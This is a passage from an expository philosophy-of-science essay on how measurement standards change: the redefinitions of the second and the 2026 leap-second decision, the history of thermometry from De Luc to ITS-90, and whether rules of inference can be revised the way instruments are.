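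A new second followed in 1956, when the committee in charge of units defined it as 1/31,556,925.9747 of the tropical year, the year of the seasons, for 1900. They got this odd number from tables of the Sun that the American astronomer Simon Newcomb had published in 1895. In Newcomb's formula the Sun moves 129,602,768.13 arcseconds in a century of 36,525 days, at the rate for 1900. A full circle is 1,296,000 arcseconds, so the year in seconds is

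36,525 × 86,400 × 1,296,000 / 129,602,768.13 = 31,556,925.9747.

Newcomb had worked from observations made between 1750 and 1892, so the new second matched the average solar second of around 1820.

The ephemeris second was uniform but awkward to use, because astronomers had to photograph the Moon against the stars for years to measure its length. In 1955, Louis Essen and Jack Parry got an alternative running at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the first practical caesium clock. The outer electron and the nucleus of a caesium-133 atom both behave like tiny magnets, which can point the same way or opposite ways. Microwaves of one particular frequency make the atom switch between these states. The operators tune the microwaves until as many atoms as possible switch, and then count the cycles.

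Essen and Parry first counted 9,192,631,830 cycles in a second of solar time, give or take 10. They then worked with William Markowitz of the US Naval Observatory, who was photographing the Moon, and in 1958 the group published a figure for the ephemeris second of 9,192,631,770, give or take 20. The atoms had not changed between the two measurements, but the Earth in the 1950s was taking slightly longer to turn than Newcomb's average, so a solar second was about 60 cycles longer than an ephemeris second.

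In 1967 the General Conference on Weights and Measures, where signatories of the Metre Convention vote on units, defined the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of this radiation. The delegates adopted the measured number but dropped the "give or take 20". This moved the uncertainty from the caesium frequency to the ephemeris second, which might differ from the new second by about two parts in a billion. Turner's phrase about an empirical proposition hardening into a rule fits this exactly. The delegates could have chosen a round nine billion without contradicting any observation, but the second would have been 2% shorter and every clock would have needed replacing.

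"A mean solar day lasts 86,400 seconds" had been true by definition, but once the Earth's day was no longer the standard, people could test the claim. It turned out to be slightly false, since the day averaged a little under two milliseconds longer than that over the following decades. To keep clocks in step with the Earth, timekeepers in 1972 began adding an occasional leap second to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the scale on which most countries base their civil time. They added 27, the last at the end of 2016.

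### How a clock can be better than the standard

Physicists have since built clocks that use laser light instead of microwaves. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) coordinates the world's units and prepares texts for its member states to vote on. Its *Draft Resolutions of the General Conference on Weights and Measures* (2026) states that the best of these optical clocks are up to 100 times as accurate as the best clocks that put the present definition of the second into practice. If caesium defines the second, how can any clock be more accurate than a caesium clock?

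The *definition* of a unit differs from its *realisation*, the apparatus that puts the definition into practice. The second is defined by an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has. In a real clock, heat radiation lowers the atoms' frequency by about two parts in 10¹⁴ at room temperature, and magnetic fields and collisions shift it as well. Physicists estimate each shift, correct for it, and record how far the estimate might be wrong in the clock's *uncertainty budget*. If the errors are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 3 and 4 units combine to 5. Berliner Zeitung's *Die Sekunde bleibt* gives the total as about one part in 10¹⁶ for caesium clocks and one part in 10¹⁸ for optical clocks. At those rates, a caesium clock would be off by a second after 317 million years and an optical clock after 31.7 billion.

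"A hundred times better" therefore compares how closely each clock matches the frequency of its own undisturbed atom. Light helps because its frequency is so high. The light in a strontium clock completes about 429 trillion cycles a second, some 47,000 times as many as the caesium microwaves, so an error of one cycle per second is a much smaller fraction of its frequency.

Nobody can state the frequency of strontium in cycles per second to 18 digits, because the second still comes from caesium. But physicists can measure the *ratio* of two optical frequencies that precisely, since the second cancels out. In 2021 a group in Boulder, Colorado, published ratios between aluminium, ytterbium and strontium clocks with uncertainties of less than one part in 10¹⁷. Such ratios also provide a check. If A, B and C are the frequencies of three clocks, then

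(A/B) × (B/C) × (C/A) = 1

however long a second is. Suppose three laboratories each measure one of these ratios to within 5 parts in 10¹⁸. The product should then be 1 to within about 9 parts in 10¹⁸. If it is off by 50 parts, somebody's uncertainty budget has left something out.

Agreement between clocks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because two clocks of the same design can share an error and still agree. Physicists therefore like to compare clocks that use different atoms, which respond differently to heat and magnetic fields. At present the clocks do not all agree. BIPM's drafters noted inconsistencies in some comparisons of optical clocks and in the worldwide set of measured ratios, so some of the clocks, or the links between them, must be worse than their builders estimated.

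Height also affects a clock's rate. Raising a clock by one centimetre speeds it up by 1.1 parts in 10¹⁸, which is as large as an optical clock's total uncertainty. Under the official guidance on its definition, the second is a unit of local time, so a clock in Denver and another in London can both keep perfect seconds and still gradually come to show different times. Agreement on a reference surface for height is therefore needed for a worldwide time scale, but not for a worldwide definition of the second, as Berliner Zeitung infers.

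### The votes of October 2026

WAM's *UAE takes part in 28th meeting of General Conference* (2026) lists the seven resolutions that the General Conference adopted at its meeting in Versailles from 13 to 15 October 2026. In the resolution on the future of the second, the delegates recorded that there was no consensus on which atom to use. Berliner Zeitung, citing a French technology site, counts 28 kinds of atom under study. One camp wants a single atom, as in 1967, while the other wants an ensemble of several, which would be new for an international unit. The conference asked its committee for a proposal, with a date for the change, by the next meeting in 2030.

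The choice of atom has slipped, which Berliner Zeitung presents as a postponement of the new second. In 2022 the member states had agreed to aim for a new second in 2030, and had hoped for proposals on the atom by 2026. Noël Dimarcq, who heads the consultative committee on time, wrote in an abstract for a conference's special session on the subject that a change requires the experts to agree on an option and the clocks to meet every mandatory criterion. One criterion is that optical clocks should contribute to calibrating international atomic time, and they had not yet met it when BIPM published its draft in January 2026.

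The delegates agreed to end the leap second. From 20 May 2027, UTC will run without adjustment, and the permitted difference between UTC and time measured by the Earth's rotation will rise from 0.9 seconds to 3,600. They had voted in 2022 to make a change of this kind by 2035. Infobae's *Quiénes son los miembros de la Conferencia General de Pesas y Medidas* (2026) reports that Russia cast the only vote against. The Guardian, as quoted in *World timekeepers approve leap hour to reduce risks to computer systems* (2026), reported that the United Kingdom also opposed the change, though a country can oppose a proposal without voting against it. Russia was concerned about its satellite navigation system, Glonass, which uses leap seconds, unlike the American GPS.

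The main reason for the change was that many computer programs cannot cope with a minute of 61 seconds. An airline booking system failed after the leap second of 2012, and Berliner Zeitung reports that more than 400 flights were at least two hours late. Some companies avoid the jump by "smearing" the extra second over a day, which makes each of their seconds about 12 millionths too long and puts their clocks out of step with those of anyone who handles the leap second differently. The Earth has also sped up a little lately, and experts at a workshop in 2025 put the chance of a negative leap second by 2035 at 30%. Nobody has ever had to remove a second, and BIPM's drafters compared the likely cost of preparing for it to that of the millennium bug. They also feared that organisations might abandon UTC for the time of some satellite system, which would defeat the purpose of a common standard.

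The first "leap hour" will be needed in several centuries, according to the draft, or possibly in thousands of years, according to IBTimes Australia's *World's Timekeepers Vote to Scrap Leap Seconds*. At the rate of slowing Dickinson gives, and starting from the present day length of about 86,400 seconds, the gap of 42T² seconds reaches one hour (3,600 seconds) after a little over nine centuries.

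Some people think civil time ought to follow the Earth. After the 2022 vote, The Seattle Times' *It's official* reported that Pavel Gabor, a priest and astrophysicist with the Vatican Observatory's research group in Arizona, thought the two kinds of time must be joined again. He saw atomic timekeeping as one more way in which the world was becoming incomprehensible to ordinary people. BIPM's draft notes that in many countries time zones already put the clock more than an hour away from the Sun, and that summer time regularly moves it by an hour. This shows that most people tolerate a gap of that size, but it doesn't really answer Gabor's complaint about incomprehensibility, because anybody can understand a time zone.

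More measurement would not resolve this disagreement, because both sides can accept the same figures for the Earth's rotation and still differ over what civil time is for. David Herald of the International Occultation Timing Association, a group that times eclipses and similar events, told Dickinson that the new arrangement rightly assigns the irregularity to the Earth's rotation. In 1900 an astronomer who found a clock drifting away from the Earth would have corrected the clock, but from 2027 she will record a correction for the Earth instead.

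### Legislation that answers to evidence

In "Making Time" (2016), Eran Tal, a philosopher of measurement, examined how the bureau produces UTC. The bureau calculates a weighted average of the readings that some eighty laboratories send in from several hundred atomic clocks, giving steadier clocks more weight. It judges steadiness against an average that the same clocks helped to produce, so it limits the weight of any one clock to keep the average from following just that clock. It then adjusts the rate of the result to agree with the few clocks for which physicists have drawn up full uncertainty budgets. No single clock shows UTC, and a laboratory learns only the following month how far its own clock was from it.

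Tal calls this a kind of legislation. The definition describes an undisturbed atom, so nobody can tell from it which real clocks run evenly. Metrologists have to decide which corrections to make and which clocks to trust, and they keep making these decisions long after adopting the definition. In 1977, for instance, timekeepers slowed international atomic time by one part in a trillion because the contributing clocks were on average well above sea level, where clocks run fast, and no one had allowed for it. Twenty years later the committee in charge of units announced that the caesium atom in the definition is one at absolute zero. Nobody had specified a temperature in 1967, and caesium clocks had since become accurate enough for it to matter.

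But Tal does not think metrologists can set the standard however they please. If they modelled their clocks badly, the corrected readings would drift apart, and metrologists could not make them agree by decree. He also rejects the opposite view, that metrologists merely discover which clocks agree, because the clocks agree so closely only after metrologists have used a model to correct them. Tal's view is close to Reichenbach's, except that Reichenbach wrote as though people make the choice once, while Tal shows them making it every month.

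### Why replace a definition that cannot be false?

The solar second did not fix a unit. "1/86,400 of the mean solar day" picks out one duration only if all mean solar days are the same length, and Spencer Jones's comparison showed that they are not. So a definition can rest on a false assumption even if the definition itself cannot be false. The ephemeris second avoided this problem because it was based on the year 1900, which happened only once, but it was hard to measure. The caesium second is easy to measure, but physicists want to replace it because no frequency can be expressed in cycles per second more precisely than the best caesium clock allows.

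These complaints are all factual. They give a reason to change the definition only to someone who wants a unit that is constant, accessible and precise, much as the cold gives a reason to heat von Wright's hut only to someone who wants to live there. A conventionalist can say that the evidence bore only on whether a second served these aims, not on whether it was *right*. Poincaré would have agreed, since he held that experience guides our choice of conventions without forcing it. But this concedes a lot, because nearly everyone who uses a clock shares these aims, and given them, observation largely determined both replacements.

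Realists about time think this account leaves something out. Newton believed that time flows evenly whether or not any clock keeps up with it, and the history of the second can look like a gradual approach to that even flow. Each standard was good enough to help build a successor that exposed the earlier standard's faults, a pattern Hasok Chang calls epistemic iteration. A realist may ask why caesium, strontium and the planets would agree so well if they were not all keeping time with something. The conventionalist answers that their agreement is a fact about clocks, and that adding that they all keep *true* time doesn't help anyone predict anything further.

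Physicists look for a slow drift between clocks that use different atoms, which might mean a constant of nature was changing. So far they have found none. If they did find one, they could not tell from the ratio of the two frequencies which atom had stayed steady. They would presumably keep whichever clock left the rest of physics simpler. A realist and Poincaré would choose the same clock, though the realist would call the simplicity evidence of truth and Poincaré would call it convenience.

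Conventionalism is harder to extend from units to rules of reasoning. Anyone can convert a statement in old seconds into new ones by multiplying, so a change of unit loses no information. No conversion factor connects two rules of inference that accept different arguments. In the 1930s Rudolf Carnap held that everyone is free to build their own logic, provided they state its rules clearly. Suppose someone adopts the rule "all A are C, all B are C, so all A are B". If she means what we mean by "all", she will conclude that all cats are dogs because both are animals, and adopting the rule does not make that conclusion true. She may be correct if she means something else by "all", but then she is not disagreeing with us about logic.

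## The view that standards and instruments correct each other: thermometers and rules of inference

Experimenters studied heat with thermometers they did not fully trust, then used what they learned to correct the thermometers. This differs from Poincaré's account, in which people lay down a standard and then measure with it. Some philosophers think all standards develop the way thermometers did, including the rules of inference. If they are right, observation can improve a standard even though nobody tests it independently.

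### The coordination problem

A thermometer maker marks the mercury's level in melting ice as 0 and in the steam of boiling water as 100, then divides the space between into a hundred equal parts. She assumes that mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. To test this, she would have to measure the mercury's volume at a series of known temperatures, but she would need a thermometer to know those temperatures. A theory of how liquids expand would not help either, because it would rest on experiments with thermometers. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, says in The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'* that his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) began when he got stuck on this circular problem.

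New York University lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* state the problem in general form. We want to measure a quantity X that we cannot observe, so we observe another quantity Y and infer X from a law X = f(Y). To find f, we would need values of both X and Y, but we have only Y. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen calls this the *coordination problem*.

Reichenbach would have told the thermometer maker to stipulate that mercury expands evenly, but someone else can stipulate the same about alcohol. The table, from Chang's book, gives the readings of three thermometers calibrated at the same 0 and 100 points and placed in the same baths.

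| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the middle bath, the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol 44 and the water 26. The table is consistent with any one of the three being right. The mercury rises by a quarter of its range in each row. If the alcohol is right, those steps cover 22, 22, 26 and 30 degrees, so mercury expands less per degree as it gets hotter. If the mercury is right, alcohol expands more per degree as it gets hotter. If the water is right, the steps cover 5, 21, 31 and 43 degrees, so mercury expands almost nine times as much per degree at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

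Experimenters could rule out water on other grounds. Water shrinks as it warms from 0 to about 4 °C and only then expands, so a water thermometer gives the same reading in melting ice and in a bath several degrees warmer. The ice melts faster when the two baths are in contact, so they are not equally hot. A thermometer must at least put baths in order of hotness, which mercury and alcohol both do.

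Even the marks at 0 and 100 were hard to establish. In the 1770s the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit in their readings of water's boiling point, according to Granados Mateo's *How scientists made temperature measurable*. The Genevan naturalist Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking the air out of a flask of water, which then reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively. Experimenters eventually found that the temperature of the steam above boiling water was steadier than that of the water itself, and they specified the pressure and the vessel.

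### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc thought he could find true temperatures without a thermometer by mixing hot and cold water. His scale ran from 0 to 80, so equal amounts of water at 0 and 80 should come to 40, and the best thermometer liquid would be the one that read closest to 40 in the mixture. In the results he published in 1772, mercury read 38.6, various plant oils read between 37.0 and 37.8, alcohol read 33.7 and water read 19.2. He wrote of mercury, "Certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers!"

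The calculation assumes that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree, or in other words that its *specific heat* is constant. Suppose instead that it changes steadily, from c at 0 to c(1 + 100k) at 100. The heat that a unit of water takes up between 0 and t is then c(t + kt²/2). Equal amounts at 0 and 100 share their heat equally, so the temperature of the mixture satisfies

t + kt²/2 = 50 + 2,500k.

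If k is zero, t is 50. De Luc's mercury reading, converted to a scale of 100, was about 48.2. That reading would be exactly right if water near boiling needed 13% less heat per degree than water near freezing. The alcohol reading, 42.1, would be right if water near boiling needed about half as much heat per degree as water near freezing. Testing whether the specific heat of water changes requires a thermometer, because it means measuring how much heat raises the water by each degree.

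De Luc's critics had conflicting theories about this. Most of them took heat to be a fluid, *caloric*. John Dalton held that water loses some of its capacity for caloric when hot and cold are mixed, so the mixture must be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy held that it must be cooler, which could have brought it nearer to what the mercury showed. Later measurements showed that water's specific heat varies by only about 1% between freezing and boiling. De Luc's assumption was therefore a good one, but he could not have known that, and the people who found it out used thermometers that others had improved since.

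Other theorists favoured gases. In 1802 Dalton and Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac both reported that all gases expand by the same fraction when heated equally. Pierre-Simon Laplace used assumptions about caloric to derive that this expansion must be proportional to temperature. But all gases could expand alike even if their rate of expansion varied with temperature, and nobody could check Laplace's assumptions.

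### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault stopped trying to prove that any liquid or gas expands evenly. He asked only whether thermometers of one type agree with each other, a property he called *comparability*. If two mercury thermometers disagree in the same bath, they cannot both be right, because the bath has only one temperature. Chang calls this last assumption the principle of single value, and he doubts that either logic or experience can prove it.

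Mercury thermometers failed because they agreed at 0 and 100 °C, where they were calibrated, but disagreed at higher temperatures. Their makers had used different kinds of glass, which expand by different amounts when heated. In a bath where Regnault's air thermometer showed 350 °C, a mercury thermometer of ordinary glass showed 354.0 and one of crystal from Choisy-le-Roi showed 360.5. He then compared two air thermometers filled to different densities, with pressures at 0 °C of 763 and 583 millimetres of mercury. Near 340 °C they differed by only 0.29 degrees.

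Regnault concluded that he would use only the air thermometer for temperatures above 100 °C. His test had shown that "mercury in glass" is not a single standard, but it could not show that air expands evenly. Suppose we relabel every air thermometer, replacing each reading t with t²/100. The marks at 0 and 100 stay where they are, and 50 becomes 25. Any two thermometers that agreed before still agree. We can therefore use comparability to rule out a type of instrument, but not to decide between scales that put temperatures in the same order.

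The test might not have singled out one type of thermometer. Air and sulphur dioxide thermometers differed by 2.95 degrees near 320 °C. If thermometers of each type had agreed perfectly with others of the same type, Regnault would have had two good standards and no way to choose between them. A defender of mercury thermometers could also insist that they all be made with the same recipe for glass. Regnault could answer only that air thermometers needed fewer restrictions of this kind.

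Regnault also relied on mercury thermometers, which he had discredited, to measure the temperature of some of the air in his apparatus, which sat in thin tubes outside the bath. According to NYU, Chang defends this by arguing that the tubes held little air and were not very hot, so a small error there hardly affected the result. Chang adds that Regnault was checking whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them.

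### Thomson's absolute scale

The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's work but objected that the air scale still depended on a particular gas at a particular pressure, so it was only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference". His 1848 paper *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale* proposed defining temperature by work instead. An engine does work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one. Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the most work any engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam or air. Thomson therefore defined the degrees so that a unit of heat passing down through any one of them yields the same work.

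Thomson was then assuming, with Carnot, that heat passes through an engine undiminished. He thought its conversion into work "probably impossible", though he mentioned in a footnote that James Joule disagreed. Joule was right, and by 1854 Thomson had a new definition. If a perfect engine takes in heat Q₁ at temperature T₁ and gives out Q₂ at T₂, then

T₁/T₂ = Q₁/Q₂.

The work is the difference, Q₁ − Q₂, so the share of the heat that becomes work is 1 − T₂/T₁. Between steam at 373 degrees above absolute zero and ice at 273, that share is 27%.

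Thomson's two definitions give different scales, though neither mentions a substance. Under the later definition, the share of heat converted into work over a drop of one degree at temperature T is 1/T. Equal steps of work are therefore equal steps in the logarithm of T, which makes the 1848 scale, in modern terms, logarithmic. If both scales are marked 0 at ice and 100 at steam, a bath that reads 50 on the later scale reads about 54 on the earlier one, where absolute zero is infinitely far down. Removing the dependence on mercury or air did not by itself settle which numbers to use. The later scale made the laws of heat simple and came close to the air thermometer.

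Nobody can build a perfect engine, so Thomson still needed a real thermometer. A gas that obeyed the law pV = nRT exactly (pressure times volume equals the amount of gas times a constant times temperature) would follow the 1854 scale, but real gases only come close. Joule and Thomson measured how far off they are by forcing gas through a porous plug from high pressure to low. An ideal gas would come out as warm as it went in, but air comes out about a quarter of a degree cooler for each atmosphere of pressure it loses.

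They measured this cooling with ordinary thermometers, which seems to repeat the earlier circularity, but errors in those thermometers have little effect on the correction. Suppose the correction to an air thermometer is 0.2 degrees, and someone works it out using a thermometer whose degrees are 1% too large. The correction will be off by only 0.002 degrees. Working it out again with the corrected thermometer reduces the error further.

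### The kelvin and the scale of 1990

Until 2019 metrologists defined the kelvin as 1/273.16 of the temperature of the triple point of water, at which ice, liquid water and vapour can exist together. They now define it by fixing the Boltzmann constant, k, which relates temperature to the energy of thermal motion, at 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. BIPM's *Mise en pratique for the definition of the kelvin in the SI* (2019) explains that the change transferred the uncertainty in k to the triple point, which is now 273.16 K plus or minus 0.0001 K.

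One way to measure temperature by this definition is to measure the speed of sound. In a very thin gas of single atoms, such as argon, the speed w satisfies

w² = 5kT/3m,

where m is the mass of an atom. At the triple point of water, sound travels through argon at about 308 metres a second. Gavioso, Steur and colleagues (2026), in *Dissemination of thermodynamic temperature by gas thermometry below 300 K*, describe how laboratories find the speed from the notes at which a hollow metal sphere of gas resonates, using microwaves to measure the sphere. The equation holds exactly only at zero pressure, where there would be no gas to carry the sound. Experimenters therefore measure at several pressures and extrapolate, or take one measurement and calculate the correction from quantum theory.

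Such measurements are slow and difficult, so most laboratories use the International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90) instead. It assigns exact temperatures to easily reproduced states, such as the freezing points of pure metals, and specifies how to interpolate between them. BIPM says these values do not change while the scale is in force, even if research shows they are biased. They are slightly biased. BIPM's *Updated Estimates of the Differences between Thermodynamic Temperature T and the ITS-90* puts true thermodynamic temperature 7.3 thousandths of a degree below the scale at the triple point of xenon (161 K), 9.7 thousandths above it at the boiling point of water, and about 52 thousandths above it, plus or minus 20, at the freezing point of copper.

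A thermometer can conform perfectly to the temperature scale of 1990 and still give the wrong temperature, because the scale differs slightly from thermodynamic temperature. This would have made no sense when the air thermometer was the standard. The boiling point of water, which once defined 100 °C, is now 99.974 °C on the 1990 scale and about 99.984 °C on the thermodynamic scale.

The international committee on thermometry is considering whether to replace the temperature scale. In the BIPM slides *Highlights of the WG-CTh since 2024*, one of its working groups proposes that at least two fundamentally different methods of measuring thermodynamic temperature should first provide new data, and that someone should estimate the cost of a change. The group also reports that laboratories have nearly finished comparing three methods between 4 K and 303 K. These methods use the speed of sound in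 a gas, the gas's response to an electric field and how it bends light.

### Starting from an imperfect standard

Chang coined the term *epistemic iteration* to describe how temperature standards developed, though the second, as a unit of time, developed in the same way. Investigators adopt an imperfect standard because they have to start somewhere. The earliest standard of temperature was the human body. People trusted the first thermoscopes, glass tubes of liquid with no numbers on them, because the liquid rose when things felt warmer. Later they trusted the tubes over their skin. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the other, but a thermoscope in the same water shows a single level.

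Mercury lost some of its authority in a similar way. In Siberia in the 1730s, Johann Gmelin's thermometer showed −120 °F, and he thought it more reliable than the senses. The reading was too low because the mercury had frozen in the tube, and mercury shrinks as it freezes. Joseph Adam Braun saw solid mercury in St Petersburg in the winter of 1759–60, and later experiments put its freezing point near −40°. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* describes how Claude Pouillet confirmed this in 1837. He used a thermocouple, which generates a current when its two metal junctions are at different temperatures, after checking it against an air thermometer. He measured a freezing point of −40.5 °C, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. None of these instruments had a proven scale, but they agreed even though they worked in different ways.

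An instrument that disagrees with all the others is harder to trust. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank in them. He equated each degree on his scale with 130 Fahrenheit degrees, which put the melting point of silver at 4,717 °F. Most other methods put it at roughly 1,700 to 2,200 °F, and the modern value is 1,763 °F. Chang argues that each rival method was about as poorly grounded as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

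These cases conform to a point that the physicist Pierre Duhem made about theories. An experiment never tests one hypothesis alone, so a wrong prediction shows only that something in the group is false. Let S be the claim that a standard is sound and A the claim that everything else in the experiment is sound, and suppose that the results match the prediction exactly when both are true. If the experimenter starts with P(S) = 0.6 and P(A) = 0.9, and the two are independent, the probability of a mismatch is 1 − 0.54 = 0.46. After a mismatch,

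P(S given mismatch) = 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.46 = 0.13,

P(A given mismatch) = 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.46 = 0.78.

Most of the blame falls on the standard. If she had trusted the standard at 0.9 and the rest at 0.6, most of the blame would have fallen on the rest. So the asymmetry of fault can change, and people can fault a standard rather than an instrument they have come to trust more. Even a conventionalist can give S a probability here, because S is a factual claim, such as that mercury stays liquid.

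Iteration does not always work. If each round of correction leaves a fraction r of the previous error, n rounds leave rⁿ of the original error, which shrinks only if r is less than 1. Chang accepts that some starting points lead nowhere and gives alchemy as an example. Even when corrections converge, this is limited evidence that the result is correct. The corrections to an air thermometer converge on the temperature that thermodynamics counts as right, so if thermodynamics were wrong, they could converge just as quickly on a wrong temperature.

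Van Fraassen reached a similar view in *Scientific Representation* (2008). *The Problem of Coordination* (2025), a preprint that applies his account to temperature, sets out his two questions: what counts as a measurement of temperature, and what is temperature? Neither can be answered before the other. A physicist today can answer both using thermodynamics, because a theory of what temperature is also determines which devices measure it. The people who developed thermodynamics had no such theory, and settled the two questions together over a couple of centuries. Van Fraassen denies that there is any "impossible god-like view" from which we could compare our thermometers with temperature itself.

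### Does agreement need a real quantity?

Realists about measurement think something must explain why the instruments converge. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts that standards develop in loops but denies that this leaves us only with coherence among our own practices. One of his examples is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin obtained it from the jiggling of tiny grains in a liquid, and Robert Millikan from the electric charge on drops of oil. Their values agreed closely, even though Millikan's calculation treated the jiggling as noise and Perrin's depended on it.

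Isaac also relies on the fact that measurements are numbers. When biologists found that guinea pigs did not fit their idea of a rodent, they could decide whether to redraw the category, but experimenters cannot decide how far apart 354.0 and 360.5 are. Repeated measurements can get closer together only if the world is stable enough, and experimenters cannot create that stability by decision. He concludes that successful measurements reveal *fixed points*, such as the boiling point of water, and the pattern of distances between them, and that these will still hold even if our theory of what temperature is turns out to be wrong.

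Coherentists can accept the stability without calling it truth. Chang told The HPS Podcast that we need not pretend to be converging on absolute truth, because convergence means having something stable enough to build on. He accepts that later standards are better than earlier ones, but by the investigators' own criteria, such as consistency and precision. This reply doesn't explain why the instruments agree. If three thermometers work by unrelated mechanisms and agree to a thousandth of a degree, it is hard to believe that the history of thermometry alone explains their agreement.

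Isaac's realism is less secure about distances than about points. The middle bath is halfway between ice and steam on the 1854 scale but not on the 1848 scale. We can check that one metre equals the next by laying rods end to end, but we can't do the same with temperatures because, as *The Problem of Coordination* notes, adding temperatures makes no sense. A realist can point to the ratio of heats in a perfect engine, which is the same for steam and air and doesn't depend on anybody's choice. But defining temperature by that ratio rather than by its logarithm was a choice. The realist therefore has good evidence that there is a physical quantity behind the readings, but that evidence doesn't pick out one scale as the true one.

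### Goodman on rules and inferences

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that rules of inference are in much the same position as thermometers. We justify an inference by showing that it follows a rule, and we justify the rule by showing that it agrees with the inferences we accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we may revise the rule or reject the inference. For example, someone may accept the rule that a good argument stays good when we add true premises to it. She infers that Pip can fly because Pip is a bird and nearly all birds fly, but then learns that Pip is a penguin. She now rejects the conclusion, so she restricts the rule to deductive arguments. In other cases she keeps the rule and gives up the inference. Goodman admitted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous.

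John Rawls later used the same method for principles of justice and named its result *reflective equilibrium*, the state in which rules and judgements about cases agree after adjustment. The method is an alternative to Husserl's appeal to insight as an account of how we know the laws of logic, since no rule or judgement has to be certain at the start. Chang sees his view as part of the same broad tradition. He cites John Dewey, who held that logic is an empirical discipline and that we improve it through our experience of inquiry.

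The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett objected in 1980 that people can reach equilibrium on a bad rule. Many people think that after a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, tails is "due". The chance of a sixth head is still 1/2, because six heads in a row (1/64) is half as likely as five (1/32). Someone who makes this mistake, the gambler's fallacy, may well endorse the general rule too. Stich and Nisbett quoted a nineteenth-century logic textbook by Henry Coppée, which taught that the longer a face of a die fails to appear, the more likely it becomes. Coppée's rule agreed with his judgements about cases, so on Goodman's account he was justified.

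Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that Coppée stopped too early. Rawls and Norman Daniels distinguished *narrow* equilibrium, between rules and judgements alone, from *wide* equilibrium, which also includes background theories and the arguments for rival rules. The gambler's rule conflicts with both the calculation above and records of coin tosses. In 3,200 series of six tosses, about 100 will begin with five heads, and about 50 of those will end with a sixth. A gambler who took all this into account would normally give up the rule.

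But he doesn't have to. He may think that coins make up for their past, and that the records come from faulty coins. If his predictions keep failing, he can apply his own rule to them and conclude that they are due to succeed. Such a gambler is hard to argue with because his beliefs cohere. Wide equilibrium makes the fallacy harder to keep up without ruling it out, and a defender who adds that the gambler's background theories must be *reasonable* has brought in another standard. Stich and Nisbett suggested deferring to the equilibrium of experts instead. This raises the question of who the experts are. Coppée, who wrote a textbook on logic and became the first president of Lehigh University, would have looked like one. (L. Jonathan Cohen went in the opposite direction and used reflective equilibrium to defend ordinary people against the charge of irrationality.)

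### Are judgements like readings?

Goodman's account resembles thermometry only if our judgements about particular inferences can serve as readings. In one respect they can, because they can fail a test of consistency like Regnault's. Many people accept "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" but reject "All insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, so mice are insects", although the two arguments have the same form. If validity depends on form alone, one of these judgements is wrong, and we can know this before we know which. But the test can easily miss the gambler's fallacy, because people can commit it consistently, just as all air thermometers would still agree with each other if we relabelled them in the same way.

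Judgements about inferences depend on rules much more than thermometer readings depend on scales. The mercury in a tube rises to the same level whatever its maker believes about heat. A person's verdict on an inference may come from the same habit that makes the rule attractive to her, in which case agreement between the verdict and the rule is no better evidence than agreement between two clocks with the same fault. Pouillet's result was convincing because air, alcohol and a thermocouple respond to heat in different ways. Wide equilibrium provides some similarly independent evidence for rules about chance, since a record of coin tosses does not depend on the gambler's habits of thought. It is hard to say what could provide an independent check on the law of contradiction.

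Isaac's contrast between numbers and categories also counts against the parallel. Logic students learn that "If A, then B" implies "If not B, then not A". But "If you want tea, there is some in the pot" does not seem to imply that if there is none in the pot, you don't want tea. Most logicians keep the rule and say that the sentence is not a genuine conditional, since the tea is there whether you want it or not. They may be right, but they have kept the rule by reclassifying an apparent counterexample, and a theorist who is free to decide which judgements count can protect almost any rule this way. The biologists could reclassify guinea pigs, but Regnault could not do the same with 354.0 and 360.5.

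Perhaps judgements about inferences are more like the sensations of warmth people had before thermometers than like thermometer readings. Without those sensations, nobody would have known what a thermoscope was for, but when the two disagreed, people often came to trust the thermoscope. Similarly, we would not recognise the probability calculus as a theory of chance if it disagreed with everything we think about dice, but we trust it over our own judgement about the sixth toss. Goodman can accept this comparison. It gives individual judgements less authority than his account may suggest, and it makes the case for a rule depend more on whatever else we can check it against. The gambler, for instance, might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if tails follows five heads. He will lose 10 cents a ticket on average, however well his rules and judgements agree.

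## The view that standards are tested by their results

A gambler who bets on tails because he thinks it is due loses money, and some philosophers count the loss as evidence against his rule. In their view, a norm of reasoning is advice of the form "to reach aim A, use method M". Whether M leads to A is a question of fact, so observation can support the norm or count against it. But someone must first choose the aim and decide how to measure success.

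### Advice about means and ends

The American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed in 1969 that the theory of knowledge should become a chapter of psychology, the one on how people get from the stimulation of their senses to beliefs about the world. Critics objected that psychology describes how people form beliefs and cannot establish how they ought to form them. Quine replied that the normative part of the subject is a branch of engineering, "the technology of truth-seeking" (quoted in Wrenn 2006, *Epistemology as Engineering?*). Quine's technologist uses mathematics to catch the gambler's fallacy, psychology to expose illusions and wishful thinking, and physics to discount the testimony of occultists. The "ought" in her advice is like the "ought" of an engineer who says how thick a beam ought to be, which is a matter of fact about steel once someone has stated the load.

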